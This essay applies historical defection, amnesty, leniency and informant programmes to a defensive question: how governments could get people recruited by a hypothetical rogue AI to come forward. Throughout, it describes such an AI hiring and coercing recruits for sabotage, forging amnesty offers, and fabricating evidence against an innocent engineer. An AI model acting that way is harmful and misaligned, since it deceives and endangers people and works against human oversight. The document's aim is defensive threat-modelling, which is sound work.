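The total number of defectors is doubtful. American advisers believed that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 were genuine. Officials counted 47,023 defectors in 1969, the peak year, but a scheme that paid third parties for bringing people in had encouraged fraud. Officials later reclassified some of that year's defectors as refugees or forced labourers. Defectors who went home could fall into Viet Cong hands again and defect a second time. The 1971 figure includes more than 2,700 prisoners of war whom the government had relabelled as defectors. Koch's study gives two figures for 1964, more than 10,000 in the summary and 5,417 in the main text.

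Most Viet Cong defectors were young, had little schooling and held low positions. They left because they were tired, frightened or needed at home, and seldom because they had changed their minds about politics. Among 166 defectors interviewed, those who had been forced to join had served a median of 7.5 months before leaving, compared with 36 months for volunteers. This fits the evidence from the LRA. But the interviews covered only people who left, so they don't show what share of either group stayed.

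The programme's worst failure was a broken promise to people who surrendered. In late November 1964, about 4,000 Viet Cong surrendered in one southern province after a propaganda campaign run from outside it. The provincial authorities didn't know about the campaign and had no food, housing or medical care for them, and most left within a week. In terms of the formula, the government had used leaflets to raise people's estimate of g, then showed 4,000 of them that its true value was close to zero.

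Smaller disappointments also damaged the programme. Defectors needed an identity card to work, and in the mid-1960s the security check for one could take six to eight months. Some officials kept part of the defectors' allowances. Interviews showed that many Viet Cong who were ready to leave hesitated because they did not know how they would support their families.

A government also needs to look likely to survive long enough to keep its promises. About 1,700 people defected in May 1963, but fewer than 100 did so in November, when a coup overthrew President Diem. In the first quarter of 1968, when the Viet Cong attacked cities across the country, 2,541 people defected, down from 10,603 in the same quarter a year earlier. Fighting and tighter Viet Cong controls also made it harder to leave, so lost confidence was probably only part of the cause. A government facing a rogue AI should therefore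 make its offer early, before people start to wonder which side will win.

The Viet Cong treated defection as a crime punishable by death. In late 1968, they entered a village near Can Tho at night and killed the whole family of a defector who had guided allied troops to Viet Cong bases. The government built special hamlets for defectors, but these were easy targets.

Senior Viet Cong rarely defected. In 1967 the South Vietnamese government promised them jobs that matched their experience, largely because the United States wanted it to. Robert Komer, who ran the American side of the wider effort to secure the countryside, later said that the government had accepted the idea in principle but never carried it out. By the end of 1971, no defector had volunteered to take the examination for returning to military service as an officer. An official who has lost relatives to the Viet Cong may be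 unwilling to work under a former enemy, even if he is willing to let him go home.

Koch found no record of any defector changing sides again during the 1968 attacks, and many fought to defend the reception centres, although critics had expected them to be a hidden enemy force. In spring 1971, however, the Viet Cong overran 31 local outposts, compared with nine in the same period of 1970, and there were signs that false defectors had joined some of the garrisons and helped the attackers. A rogue AI could also send people to claim an amnesty and report back. Investigators could accept claimants' information about past jobs while withholding the names and addresses of other defectors.

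It is uncertain whether all this changed the war. American officials thought the programme gave better value than any other operation in Vietnam. Its cost per defector rose from $14 in the early years to $350 in 1969. Konrad Kellen, another RAND researcher, believed there were never enough defectors to hurt the Viet Cong seriously. His objection applies less to an AI with three recruits inside a water company, since losing any one of them might ruin the plan.

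### Staying out

The formula describes a single decision, but a recruiter can ask again. *Recidivism Risks in the "Differential Assistance" Process for People Exiting Criminal Groups* (Downing, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in a Colombian exit programme. Half had received an invitation to join or rejoin an armed group since entering the programme, and the offer often came with money. Many presumably refused. But somebody in the armed groups had to find each of those people, whereas an AI could message every former recruit each week for years at almost no cost.

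Colombia has let fighters leave individually as well as in groups. By May 2016 its reintegration agency had registered roughly 60,000 former fighters and recorded a reoffending rate of 20%, according to Colombia Reports' *Education key to keep Colombia's ex-combatants on the straight and narrow* (2016). In *Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia*, Kaplan and Nussio (2018) matched a representative survey of former fighters with police records to find out who reoffended. According to The Society Pages' summary of the results, people who had first joined for personal motives were more likely to return to crime, while those with strong family ties, children or more education were less likely to. Worsening economic prospects made little difference.

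The last finding is hard to reconcile with the evidence on cotton prices in central Africa. Money may affect the decision to leave more than the decision to stay out, or the two groups may differ. People who finish school may also have been more determined to change from the start, in which case paying for everybody's schooling would help less than the figures suggest. Police records also miss undetected crimes. Still, the result is a warning against an exit programme for AI recruits that offers only a payment. The cleaner may also need someone to call when the next message arrives.

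Since 2016, Nigeria has run a residential programme, Operation Safe Corridor, for men who leave the armed group Boko Haram and whom the authorities judge to be low-risk. They receive counselling and job training at a camp in Gombe State before returning home. A man considering surrender can't be sure whether officers will class him as low-risk and send him to the camp, or as dangerous and send him to prison. His estimate of q therefore depends on how he expects them to class him after he surrenders.

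### Disputed promises in Uganda

Uganda's Amnesty Act of 2000 offered a blanket amnesty to rebels who gave up fighting, and more than 27,000 have returned under it. Its most disputed case is that of Thomas Kwoyelo. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted him as a boy, and he became a commander. Ugandan troops captured him in Congo in 2009. He renounced the rebellion and applied for amnesty, but prosecutors refused it and charged him with crimes against civilians.

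In 2011 Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that Kwoyelo had the same right to amnesty as the thousands who had already received it, including Banya, whom the army had also captured. The state appealed, and in 2015 the Supreme Court let the trial go ahead, ruling that the Act did not cover grave crimes against civilians. A court convicted Kwoyelo in 2024 and sentenced him to 40 years in prison. The government had let the Act's amnesty provisions lapse in 2012 and restored them a year later.

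Many victims had good reason to want a trial, and a country can decide not to forgive massacres. But a fighter listening to the radio in 2005 had heard of a blanket amnesty, and ten years later courts were still working out what it covered. A narrower offer that listed the excluded crimes from the start would have been easier to believe.

Even if an amnesty lists the crimes it excludes, an AI's recruits may not be able to tell whether it covers them, because they may not know what their actions caused. If the device at the water company cut off a hospital's water and two patients died, the cleaner might not have heard, and so could not tell whether an amnesty that excluded causing death applied. One solution is to let a lawyer put the facts to a prosecutor without naming the client, and get a written answer before the client comes in.

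A promise also binds only those who made it. Dominic Ongwen, another LRA commander abducted as a child, surrendered to American forces in January 2015 and was soon in The Hague. The International Criminal Court, which had sought his arrest for almost ten years, later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An AI could easily have a courier in one country carry parts for a device in another. The courier would need to know that both countries, and any international court with an interest, accepted the deal.

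Prosecutors are under the most pressure to break a promise of amnesty once a recruit has confessed and handed over their messages. A trial at that point would satisfy the public without harming the case. But the AI would make sure other recruits heard about it, and they would then be less likely to come forward. This is the best argument for putting the amnesty in a statute that binds prosecutors, instead of leaving each of them to decide.

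### People hired online by Russian services

Russian intelligence services have been recruiting Ukrainians through the messaging app Telegram to burn vehicles and plant explosives. This is the closest recent parallel to an AI that hires strangers. The recruits never meet their employer and often don't know who it is, and most do it for the money. A source in JusticeInfo's *The young agents of Russia* says recruiters find children on Telegram and start them on innocent tasks before giving them serious ones. One 17-year-old in the article, Mykhailo, was convicted of treason. The youngest known recruit was 11, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

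Ukraine's security service, the SSU, launched a Telegram chatbot for reporting recruitment attempts in mid-December 2024. It is called "Burn the FSB-man", after the Russian security service that does much of the recruiting. People send in the offer they received and the recruiter's phone number or nickname, and the SSU promises confidentiality. In an update on the campaign, the SSU counted more than 1,300 reports of recruitment attempts. It has given public awards to teenagers who reported, including two from Kryvyi Rih aged 14 and 17, and it credits reports from four others with preventing serious crimes and identifying the Russians behind the offers.

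These results come from the agency that runs the campaign, and there is no count of the people who received an offer and kept quiet. But 1,300 is a substantial number of reports, which suggests that people will report a stranger's approach if doing so is easy. That is encouraging for the water company, because a single report can ruin a plan that needs several recruits.

Almost all the published successes involve people who had refused. The campaign has much less to offer someone who has already burned a car. Its launch announcement warned that sabotage and terrorism carry up to ten years in prison, from the age of 14. According to the page for the SSU's *Burn the FSB-man*, the campaign's film stresses that punishment is inevitable. Ukraine's treason law exempts a citizen who accepted a task from a foreign state and voluntarily reports it, but only if they did nothing to carry it out. For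 anyone who has started to carry out the task, q may look close to zero. The term (d + q − 1)P is then negative however good the police are, and a longer sentence makes it more negative.

According to dev.ua, when people refuse a task, recruiters threaten them with weapons and also threaten to send compromising material about them to Ukraine's security service. Recruiters can therefore use the first small job to force a second. A heavy penalty for the first job makes exposure more frightening, so the Ukrainian courts are unintentionally helping the recruiters. A reliable amnesty for early, minor jobs would remove this leverage, because a teenager who had already told the police everything would have nothing left for the recruiter to expose.

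Germany faces the same method of recruitment, and its criminal code is more explicit about leniency for recruits who come forward. Under section 87, which covers agents who prepare sabotage, a court may reduce or waive the penalty for somebody who gives up voluntarily and tells the authorities what they know in time to prevent the sabotage. Under sections 98 and 99, on working as an agent for a foreign power, people whom that power pressured into the work escape punishment for that offence if they stop voluntarily and report at once, though they would still be liable for a fire they had already started.

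German law thus firmly protects coerced recruits, but paid recruits must confess first and then hope for a lenient judge. That is a sensible order of priority, and the requirement to report in time also guards against people who plan to take the money and claim forgiveness later. It is unclear how many people have used either country's exemptions, because a recruit who came forward early would seldom appear in a trial, and an intelligence service would have little reason to publicise the case while the recruiter was still sending messages.

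### Which of the AI's recruits would come forward

Evidence from the LRA and Vietnam suggests that coerced recruits are the most likely to accept an amnesty. They gain little from staying, and the main obstacle to leaving is the expected harm from retaliation (rH). An amnesty without protection could therefore fail even if they trusted it completely. But if the AI's only threat is to expose what they did, the amnesty itself removes most of the danger.

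Recruits who know they are working for an AI would weigh their chance of being caught against the chance that the amnesty will be honoured. Those who think they won't be caught have no reason to confess, and a campaign about harsh sentences won't change that. Publicising a few arrests alongside a few kept promises would help more. The best time to reach recruits is probably after the first odd job, when they have done little that needs forgiving and the AI has not yet asked for much.

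The word "amnesty" might frighten unwitting workers by implying that they had committed a crime. It would be simpler and better for the police to say publicly that they want information about certain deliveries and will not prosecute people who did not know they were working for a rogue AI.

There is no direct evidence on how these programmes would work for recruits who are emotionally attached to the AI. Part of what keeps them involved is their relationship with it, which they may lose for good if they come forward. Parents' appeals to fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) are a reason to involve relatives, since they offered the fighters another relationship to return to. Involving relatives could fail badly, though, if the recruit had turned to the AI because of their family.

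Convinced recruits would be the hardest to reach, as the shortage of senior defectors in Vietnam suggests. A 1966 study that Koch quotes concluded that hardship alone would not make a Viet Cong leader defect; he also needed a political reason he could accept. Lieutenant Colonel Le Xuan Chuyen, the deputy chief of a Viet Cong division, was one of the few who found such a reason, and he later ran the national reception centre in Saigon. People who joined an AI because they thought machines deserved rights might need a lawful organisation where they could keep arguing for those rights.

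### Telling a real offer from a forged one

A rogue AI could make fake amnesty offers. It might copy a ministry's website, or phone a recruit in the voice of a real prosecutor and ask what they would be willing to say. A recruit who answered honestly would reveal to the AI that they wanted to leave. A few such calls could also make recruits distrust genuine offers.

Forgery weakens the techniques that worked best in past insurgencies. Fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army believed radio appeals to defect because they recognised the voices of their parents and former commanders, which software can now imitate. In Vietnam, American and South Vietnamese planes dropped hundreds of millions of leaflets a month, and many defectors named the safe-conduct pass as an important reason for leaving. Anybody with a printing press could have copied the pass, but a forgery would have done little harm because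 the holder still had to walk up to a real soldier or official to use it.

An amnesty for AI recruits could likewise be offered through any channel but accepted only in person. The government would announce that a genuine official will never ask a recruit to confess by phone, link or chat, and that recruits can accept only by going to a police station, court or lawyer's office of their choice. A forger who copied the announcement would gain nothing, because it would send people to the real police.

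The SSU's campaign does part of this. During a national news broadcast, television presenters have read out the name of the official chatbot, a hotline number and the ordinary police number, so a teenager can check a message against the details that were broadcast. The chatbot is more vulnerable than the phone numbers because it runs on the same app that the recruiters use, where it would be easy to make a copy with a slightly different name. That risk may be acceptable for a schoolboy reporting an offer he refused, but somebody who has already burned a car has more to lose and would be safer going to a police station with a lawyer.

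The person at the counter should then give the recruit a signed paper naming the acts it covers, the authorities it binds and the official responsible. The recruit's lawyer should keep a copy and could confirm the paper by visiting the prosecutor's office. An AI might still corrupt the official or track the recruit to the station through street cameras. Several entrances and a busy waiting room would help against the tracking. Libraries, clinics and town halls could also take in recruits and bring a police officer to them, since footage of someone entering a library reveals very little.

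## Leniency for the first to confess

An amnesty would let the cleaner from the water company stop working for the AI, admit what they had done and go home. Leniency requires more of the cleaner, who gets a lighter penalty only in exchange for evidence against someone else, such as the technician who built the device. Prosecutors often keep the best terms for the first person to come forward, so each accomplice has to worry that another will confess first.

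### A model of the race

Suppose a recruit who stays with the AI gains w, and loses F if the police catch them. The police find the recruit through their own work with probability α. If they don't, another recruit may confess first, with probability s, and lead them to the same person. Staying is worth

w − [α + (1 − α)s]F

The first to confess gives up w but escapes the penalty, and so gets 0. Anyone who comes later pays F.

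With w = 1, F = 10 and α = 0.05, staying is worth 0.5 to a recruit who is certain that nobody else will talk (s = 0), so the recruit stays. A 10% chance that somebody else will confess first raises the total risk of punishment from 5% to 14.5%, and staying is then worth −0.45. The recruit should confess once s passes about 5%.

A recruit's small fears that each of the others will confess also add up as the group grows. If each has a 2% chance of confessing, s is about 4% with two other recruits, and staying is still the better choice. With three, s is nearly 6%, and staying is no longer better.

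A recruit's fear of the others helps the police only if they also offer leniency. If confessing brought the full penalty of 10 units, a frightened recruit would do better to keep hiding. The offer also has to favour the first person to confess, because a recruit who could get the same terms at any time might as well wait until somebody else talked.

Even a good offer may produce no confessions. If all the recruits expect silence, s is 0 and each does better by staying. The same terms can therefore lead to silence or to a rush to confess, depending on what the recruits expect of one another. Retaliation makes silence more likely. If the AI inflicted 2 units of harm on a recruit for confessing, the recruit would need to see a 26% chance of betrayal before coming forward. Another assumption in the model is that the recruit believes the prosecutor.

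### Price-fixing cartels

Most research on leniency concerns cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. In August 1993 the US Department of Justice overhauled a leniency programme that had achieved little and began to offer immunity to companies and their staff.

Nobody can count the cartels that stay secret, so *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how a leniency reform should change the number that are discovered. Discoveries should jump at first if leniency exposes existing cartels, then fall if it also deters new ones, because there are fewer left to find. Miller tested this on every criminal cartel case the US government brought over 20 years. Discoveries peaked after the reform and then fell, which is consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence, but the fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had learned to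 hide better.

Companies in cartels seem to confess with much less hurry than officials suggest when they describe leniency as a race to the authority's door. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, examined 338 applications in European Commission cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014. Of these, 54% came after the Commission had opened an investigation, and applications within the same cartel arrived an average of 32 weeks apart. For the United States, Zhou quotes an estimate that 80% to 90% of applications came after an investigation had begun. An earlier study by Zhou and Gartner, *Delays in Leniency Application*, found that companies often apply long after their cartel has collapsed.

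Zhou also reports more encouraging results. In 2002 the Commission guaranteed a full waiver of the fine to the first company that came forward with evidence before an investigation. The Commission had received such early confessions in only 24% of the cartels it detected under the previous rules, and that share nearly tripled under the guarantee. The firm promise seems to have encouraged early confessions, although the data cover only cartels that the Commission eventually punished.

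The second result is that a raid on one cartel sped up confessions in other cartels that shared members with it, but not in the raided cartel itself. Of 176 leniency applications from these linked cartels, 78 came within six months of a raid on a related one. A company whose files have just been seized probably expects investigators to find evidence of its other agreements. An arrest at the water company might likewise alarm a recruit who had done a different job for the same AI, if the recruit heard about it and saw the connection.

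Immunity from prosecution does not stop victims from suing. A US law known as ACPERA reduced the damages that companies owed if they confessed, but the number of applications for leniency hardly changed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government, counted 78 in the six years before the law and 81 in the six years after. After the law, however, more of the successful applicants reported crimes that the authorities had not known about. The cleaner might also ask whether the water company could still sue, and a prosecutor should have an answer ready.

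### Leniency and rewards in the laboratory

Researchers can count every cartel when the cartels form in an experiment. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), 390 people in Stockholm and Rome played rival sellers in anonymous pairs. In each round, a pair could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, and then each player chose a price. A successful cartel earned each member up to 80 extra points a round. Where cartels were illegal, they faced a 10% chance of detection in each round and a fine of 200 points per member.

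Each player played under one of four sets of rules. Under the first, cartels were legal. Under the second, a member who reported the cartel still paid the full fine. Under the third, leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing. Under the fourth, reward, a member who reported alone paid nothing and also received the partner's fine.

| Rules | Pairs in a cartel in an average round | Chance per round that a member reported the cartel |
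|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 96% | Reporting not possible |
| Fines only | 58% | 9% |
| Leniency | 26% | 51% |
| Rewards | 23% | 94% |

Leniency cut the number of cartels by more than half compared with fines alone. It also did lasting damage to trust. Nearly 40% of pairs convicted under fines alone immediately formed a new cartel, but players whose partner had secretly reported them under leniency almost never did.

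Rewards had an even stronger effect on reporting. Players formed 120 cartels and reported 118 of them in the same round. Yet they tried to form cartels more often than under leniency, apparently because many hoped to trick a partner into one and collect the fine. A person who accepted a job from a rogue AI only to report it could be very useful to the police, but would do harm by first drawing a friend into the plan to have someone to betray.

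Under fines alone, players whose partner had undercut the agreed price reported the cartel in 29% of cases, although they lost 200 points by doing so. The threat of being reported helped to keep partners to the agreed price. An AI could threaten a disobedient cleaner in the same way, and it would pay no fine for sending the police an anonymous message. Leniency would protect the cleaner only if they could reach the police before the message did.

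The players risked a few euros and had no reason to fear violence, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often criminals would confess. When Bigoni and colleagues published the study in 2012, they suggested that its findings might also apply to corruption and fraud. For an AI's recruits, the biggest difference is that every player knew that exactly one partner could report them.

### Repentant terrorists and mafiosi in Italy

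Italy first used leniency on a large scale against the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group that kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978. A 1980 law reduced sentences for terrorists who broke with their group and helped the police. A 1982 law reduced sentences for people who confessed only their own crimes, and reduced them further for those who gave evidence against others. A recruit attached to an AI might confess their own crimes for the smaller reduction even if they refused to give evidence against others.

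The best-known of these witnesses was Patrizio Peci, whom police arrested in 1980. His former comrades murdered his brother the following year. Peci called his autobiography *I, the Vile One*, according to a newspaper article on *In the Media*, the press coverage page of LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. The article credits Italy with using repentant members effectively. This common view is probably correct, but Moro's murder had also cost the group sympathy and the police had reorganised, so it is hard to know how much the laws achieved alone.

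Better evidence comes from the Mafia. Since 1991 Italy has offered members who testify shorter sentences, protection and sometimes money. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2009), in *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime*, use murders to measure the effect, because the police learn of nearly all murders whether or not anybody talks. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991, then fell to 119 by 2007. A general fall in crime does not explain the drop, because bank robberies, kidnappings for purposes other than ransom, and non-Mafia murders in regions with little Mafia activity increased during the 1990s.

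Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that other things happened at the same time. In 1992 the Sicilian Mafia murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the judges who had led the fight against it, and the state responded with a crackdown. Murders may also fall because one clan has defeated its rivals. The researchers therefore also compared the number of cases prosecutors brought with the number the police had reported to them. For Mafia-type groups, the ratio rose to about two, while for ordinary criminal groups it stayed near one. One would expect this if witnesses were telling prosecutors about crimes the police had missed.

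Accomplices rarely cooperated before they were under investigation, and bosses such as Totò Riina never cooperated, even when they faced several life sentences. A Mafia soldier who expects an acquittal also has little reason to bargain. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2014), the published version of the study, concludes that the programme's success depended on how efficient the judicial system was.

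The programme did poorly against the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, which recruits mainly among blood relatives. Only about 100 of the 833 witnesses under protection at the end of 2008 had given evidence about it. An AI has no relatives to recruit, but it might recruit several members of one family and rely on their ties to each other.

### The supergrass trials

In the early 1980s, police in Northern Ireland persuaded members of republican and loyalist armed groups to testify against large numbers of former comrades. The press called these witnesses supergrasses, from "grass", British slang for an informer. *Converting Terrorists*, a study of the policy, reports that the police recruited most of them during interrogation after arrest or sentencing. It lists money, a new identity and immunity from prosecution among the inducements.

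The trials took place in Diplock courts, where a judge sat without a jury. Juries acquitted far more often than these courts, according to *O korzystaniu z instytucji świadka koronnego do zwalczania terroryzmu*, a Polish article on the use of accomplice witnesses against terrorism.

At first the policy seemed to work. Accomplice evidence led four people to plead guilty or be convicted in 1982, 69 in 1983 and 11 in 1984, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of the British parliament. But in 1984 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 14 of those tried the year before. Courts acquitted another 88 people in such trials between the start of 1983 and March 1985, according to the Attorney-General's answer in Hansard. Hansard also records a minister telling parliament later that month that 99 people had been acquitted at trial or on appeal since 1982, which does not quite fit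 the earlier figure.

More than a dozen supergrasses had retracted their evidence by 1986, according to The Irish Times' *Latest failures cast doubt on feasibility of the supergrass system*, and the Court of Appeal had quashed further convictions. Many of those convictions had rested only on the word of a witness who had committed serious crimes and had much to gain. The authorities then gave up the system, according to a Times Higher Education review of legal scholar Steven Greer's book on the trials.

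Greer contrasts this failure with much more successful programmes in Italy, England, the United States and Germany, according to the publisher's summary on Booktopia. One difference is that Italian courts could not convict a mafioso on an accomplice's word alone. Since 2001 an Italian witness has also had to disclose everything within six months, and enters the programme only if officials judge the testimony reliable. *Converting Terrorists* rejects the comparison with Italy, partly because the armed groups in Northern Ireland had considerable public support. That support may explain why witnesses there faced such pressure to retract, but it doesn't make an unsupported accusation safer to rely on.

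A 2005 law brought such witnesses back under the name "assisting offenders". It added safeguards, but The Detail's *Transparency key to supergrass success* objects that a court may still be able to convict without other evidence.

An AI could create a version of this problem that Northern Ireland did not have. If it showed several recruits the same messages, forged to look as if an honest engineer had sent them, the recruits might all sincerely name the engineer as an accomplice. Their confessions would seem to corroborate each other, even though the accusation came entirely from the AI. A second confession should count as support only for things the recruit saw or did without relying on the AI, such as meeting the engineer in person.

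### Recruits who have never met

The race to confess depends on recruits being able to incriminate one another. If the AI deals with each recruit separately and none can identify anyone else, s is 0, and staying in the earlier example is worth 0.5 no matter how many others confess. The AI could also tell each recruit that they are the only one.

Keeping people apart is harder when they have to handle the same object. The courier collected the parcel at the technician's door and delivered it to the cleaner, so the courier can identify both. If the technician and the cleaner each see a 10% chance that the courier will talk, staying is worth −0.45 to each. The AI could instead have the parcel left in a locker and collected a day later. That would hide the recruits from each other, but the locker company would have a record of both visits.

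The courier knew nothing of the plan, so needs no deal and may simply answer when a detective asks about the delivery. A careful technician should therefore worry more about someone like the courier than about accomplices who know the plan. This is another reason for the police to interview unwitting workers early.

Where recruits are isolated, all the pressure to confess has to come from the police. With s at 0, the recruit in the example should confess only if the chance of independent detection rises above 10%. The European, Italian and Northern Irish evidence suggests that leniency often works this way, since many of the people who talked did so after investigators had reached them or their group. Leniency would then be more useful as an offer to a known suspect than as a way to find the first one.

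### Starting a race with an announcement

The authorities could try to raise s by telling the public that other recruits exist. After finding the device, the police might announce that at least three people had helped to put it there, and that the first to come forward with evidence would escape prosecution. The cleaner, who had thought they were the only recruit, would then have to worry that one of the others might confess first.

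An announcement works only if the cleaner believes it and thinks the others could lead the police to them. A photograph of the device or its packaging would prove that investigators had found something, but not that the technician knew the cleaner's name. An arrest would probably be more persuasive than any statement, as the raids on linked cartels suggest. But a false claim about accomplices could make people distrust later offers, and it might push a frightened person into inventing an accomplice to satisfy the police.

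The AI would read the announcement too, and its easiest reply would be to tell every recruit that somebody else had already confessed. If only the first person to confess is rewarded, anyone who believed this would have no reason to come forward. Competition authorities have partly solved this problem. They let a lawyer ask whether first place is still available and reserve it while the client gathers evidence, and they give smaller reductions to companies that confess later. For an AI's recruits, the lawyer should ask in person.

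Officials also have to decide what a recruit must be first to confess to. If the rule covered everything the AI had ever done, a courier in another city could claim the only grant of leniency by confessing to a trivial errand. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, show that when a leniency programme links a company's cartels in different products, the company may have an incentive to form a "sacrificial" cartel and confess to it to reduce convictions in more valuable markets. An AI could similarly use up the grant by sacrificing a minor recruit, without the recruit's consent. Offering leniency to the first person to confess in each plot would limit the damage, although the police may not know at the start where one plot ends and the next begins.

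### What a lone recruit can offer

A recruit who has dealt only with the AI cannot name an accomplice, but can hand over other things:

- **Payments.** The account or cryptocurrency wallet that paid the cleaner may also have paid others.
- **Messages.** Their timing and content might reveal what the AI knows and which records it has broken into.
- **Devices.** Engineers could examine the box in the socket to learn which servers it contacts and who sold its parts.
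- **Places.** Cameras near a parcel locker may have recorded the person who used it before the cleaner.

Each of these could help detectives find the technician, so one isolated recruit's confession can still increase the danger for the rest. Such leads also avoid much of the trouble with the supergrasses, because a device in a socket is evidence whatever a court thinks of the cleaner's honesty. Some leads would lose value quickly, since the AI could abandon a server within minutes of suspecting a confession. The first interview should therefore cover the device and the accounts, and a full statement can wait.

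Acconcia and colleagues' model fits this situation better than the race does. It has one boss and one agent, who carries out the crime and can then testify against the boss. Leniency makes the agent's job less risky, so the boss can hire the agent for less money, but it also makes the boss more likely to go to prison. The best policy balances these effects. If the agent would suffer badly from retaliation, the policy may have to include a reward as well as a shorter sentence.

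No court can imprison an AI boss. In the model, the whole benefit of leniency comes from the boss's expected punishment. If that is zero, leniency would only make agents cheaper to hire, and a government that wanted to deter the crime should offer none. But evidence can still disrupt an AI's plans if it lets engineers shut down a server or remove a device before it starts working. The penalty reduction should therefore depend mainly on how much the recruit's information disrupts those plans, and much less on whether it leads to another conviction.

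### Trading away the less guilty

The people with the most information to offer are often the guiltiest. Suppose the AI had hired a manager at the water company, who chose the cleaner, bribed the supervisor and knew what the device was for. The manager could go free by giving prosecutors two names, while the cleaner, who had dealt only with a chat window and had no one to name, went to prison. Such bargains have been uncomfortable in Italy, where Calogero Ganci, one of Falcone's killers, later cooperated with the courts and told them he was doing it to give his children a better future.

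Prosecutors can reply that, without the manager's evidence, they might not find the device in time or convict anybody. The US cartel programme excludes ringleaders, which is fairer but may discourage the people who know most from confessing. Bigoni and colleagues tried such a rule in their experiment and found that it deterred cartels just as well, although prices rose. They call the result very preliminary because they had not designed the experiment to test it.

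Excluding organisers completely would be a mistake if lives were at risk. A better rule would keep full immunity for people with minor roles and offer organisers only a shorter sentence. Nobody would get credit for helping to convict someone less responsible than themselves. The manager could still tell the police about the cleaner, which might lead them to the device, but the manager's sentence would be reduced for helping to find the device.

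A judge might also want to limit the cleaner's sentence to no more than the manager's. That would be fair, but it would weaken the race to confess. If the limit cut the cleaner's penalty from 10 to 5 in the earlier example, staying would be worth about 0.3 even with a 10% chance of betrayal, and the cleaner would keep quiet. Prosecutors could reduce this problem by applying the limit only to people in minor roles, so that anyone who recruited or paid others still faced the full penalty for coming forward second.

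## Paying for information

An informant reward is a payment for information, whether it comes from a recruit or an outsider. The supervisor at the water company, for example, has committed no crime and so has no use for leniency, but noticed an unfamiliar box in the control building the morning after the cleaner's visit. If the supervisor tells the police, detectives could recover the device before anybody confesses. The incumbent needs such information for most of its other methods, including punishing only the guilty.

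### Why insurgents depend on silence

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) models an insurgency as a contest over what civilians tell the government. Rebels choose how much violence to commit, and some of it hurts civilians. The government chooses how much force to use and how much to spend on services. Civilians then decide whether to inform, depending on their politics, the services they expect, the harm the rebels have done them and the risk of revenge. Rebels who understand this keep their violence just below the level at which civilians would inform.

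*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) says a government can lower that level by harming fewer civilians or by making it harder for rebels to take revenge on informants. Neither requires people to love the government. According to War on the Rocks, a later book by Berman and colleagues argues that the US military should focus on getting information instead of winning hearts and minds.

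A simplified version of the civilian's choice is to inform if

b + R > k + rH

Here R is the reward, k is the trouble of reporting, rH is again the expected harm from retaliation, and b is what the person gains if the government succeeds, including the satisfaction of doing their duty. If retaliation would be as bad as losing $100,000, cutting its chance from 10% to 2% encourages reporting as much as an $8,000 reward would.

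An informant therefore needs a safe channel, protection afterwards and a reason to speak, and money supplies only the reason. They also need to know something useful, which a reward can't change. The theory may fit an AI's recruits poorly on this point. Villagers know when insurgents have burned a shop, but people living near the technician may not know that a rogue AI exists. The AI could do a great deal of harm before they had any reason to turn against it.

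### Mobile phones in Iraq

Iraq built most of its mobile phone network during the war that followed the 2003 American invasion. Phones could help insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs, but they could also let frightened neighbours report the insurgents in private. Shapiro and Weidmann tested which effect was larger, using the dates and locations of phone towers and military records of nearly 170,000 attacks between 2004 and 2009.

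They first compared monthly changes in the number of towers in 63 districts with changes in attacks the following month. In their strictest comparison, a typical increase of about two towers reduced attacks by 10%. That estimate is only weakly significant, and the effect faded after about two months.

A second test compared attacks around each of 1,859 towers in the 120 days before and after it was switched on. Some towers brought a signal to places that had none, while others mainly added capacity where people already had one. Where at least half the area was newly covered, attacks fell by about 0.67 per fifteen days relative to the other towers. This is evidence that the drop didn't simply reflect the phone company's skill at guessing where violence would fall, because attacks should then have dropped around both kinds of tower. The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant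 when the researchers counted only towers whose area was at least 90% newly covered.

The army could also have used the new network to eavesdrop on insurgents. Shapiro and Weidmann think tips mattered more, because attacks declined near the new towers as well as across whole districts, and declined most in Sunni areas, where informing in person was especially dangerous. But the two researchers had no records of the tips. They also cite a study of Africa that found more conflict where phone coverage arrived, and suggest that many African governments could not act on callers' tips. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, note that insurgents in Iraq threatened phone companies for failing to maintain their networks, whereas those in Afghanistan and India targeted mobile communications.

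A cell tower in Iraq cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which is cheap for a measure that may have prevented attacks for months. Another phone line might do little against a rogue AI that can listen to calls, so a closer equivalent would be a police counter where people can give information in person.

### How civilian deaths affected tips

Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, had declassified counts of useful tips, which the phone study lacked. The counts covered 13 Iraqi provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008, and they compared them with press reports of civilians killed by accident in the fighting. The number of deaths varies from week to week partly by chance, because a stray bullet may or may not hit a passer-by. Shaver and Shapiro used these weekly changes to separate the effect of the deaths from longer trends in the war.

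Each civilian killed by insurgents led to about 0.2 more tips the following week. Each civilian killed by the American-led coalition led to about 0.64 fewer tips when the researchers weighted the provinces, but the drop was not statistically significant without the weights. An earlier version of the paper, by Shaver and Shapiro (2016), estimated larger effects for killings by both sides.

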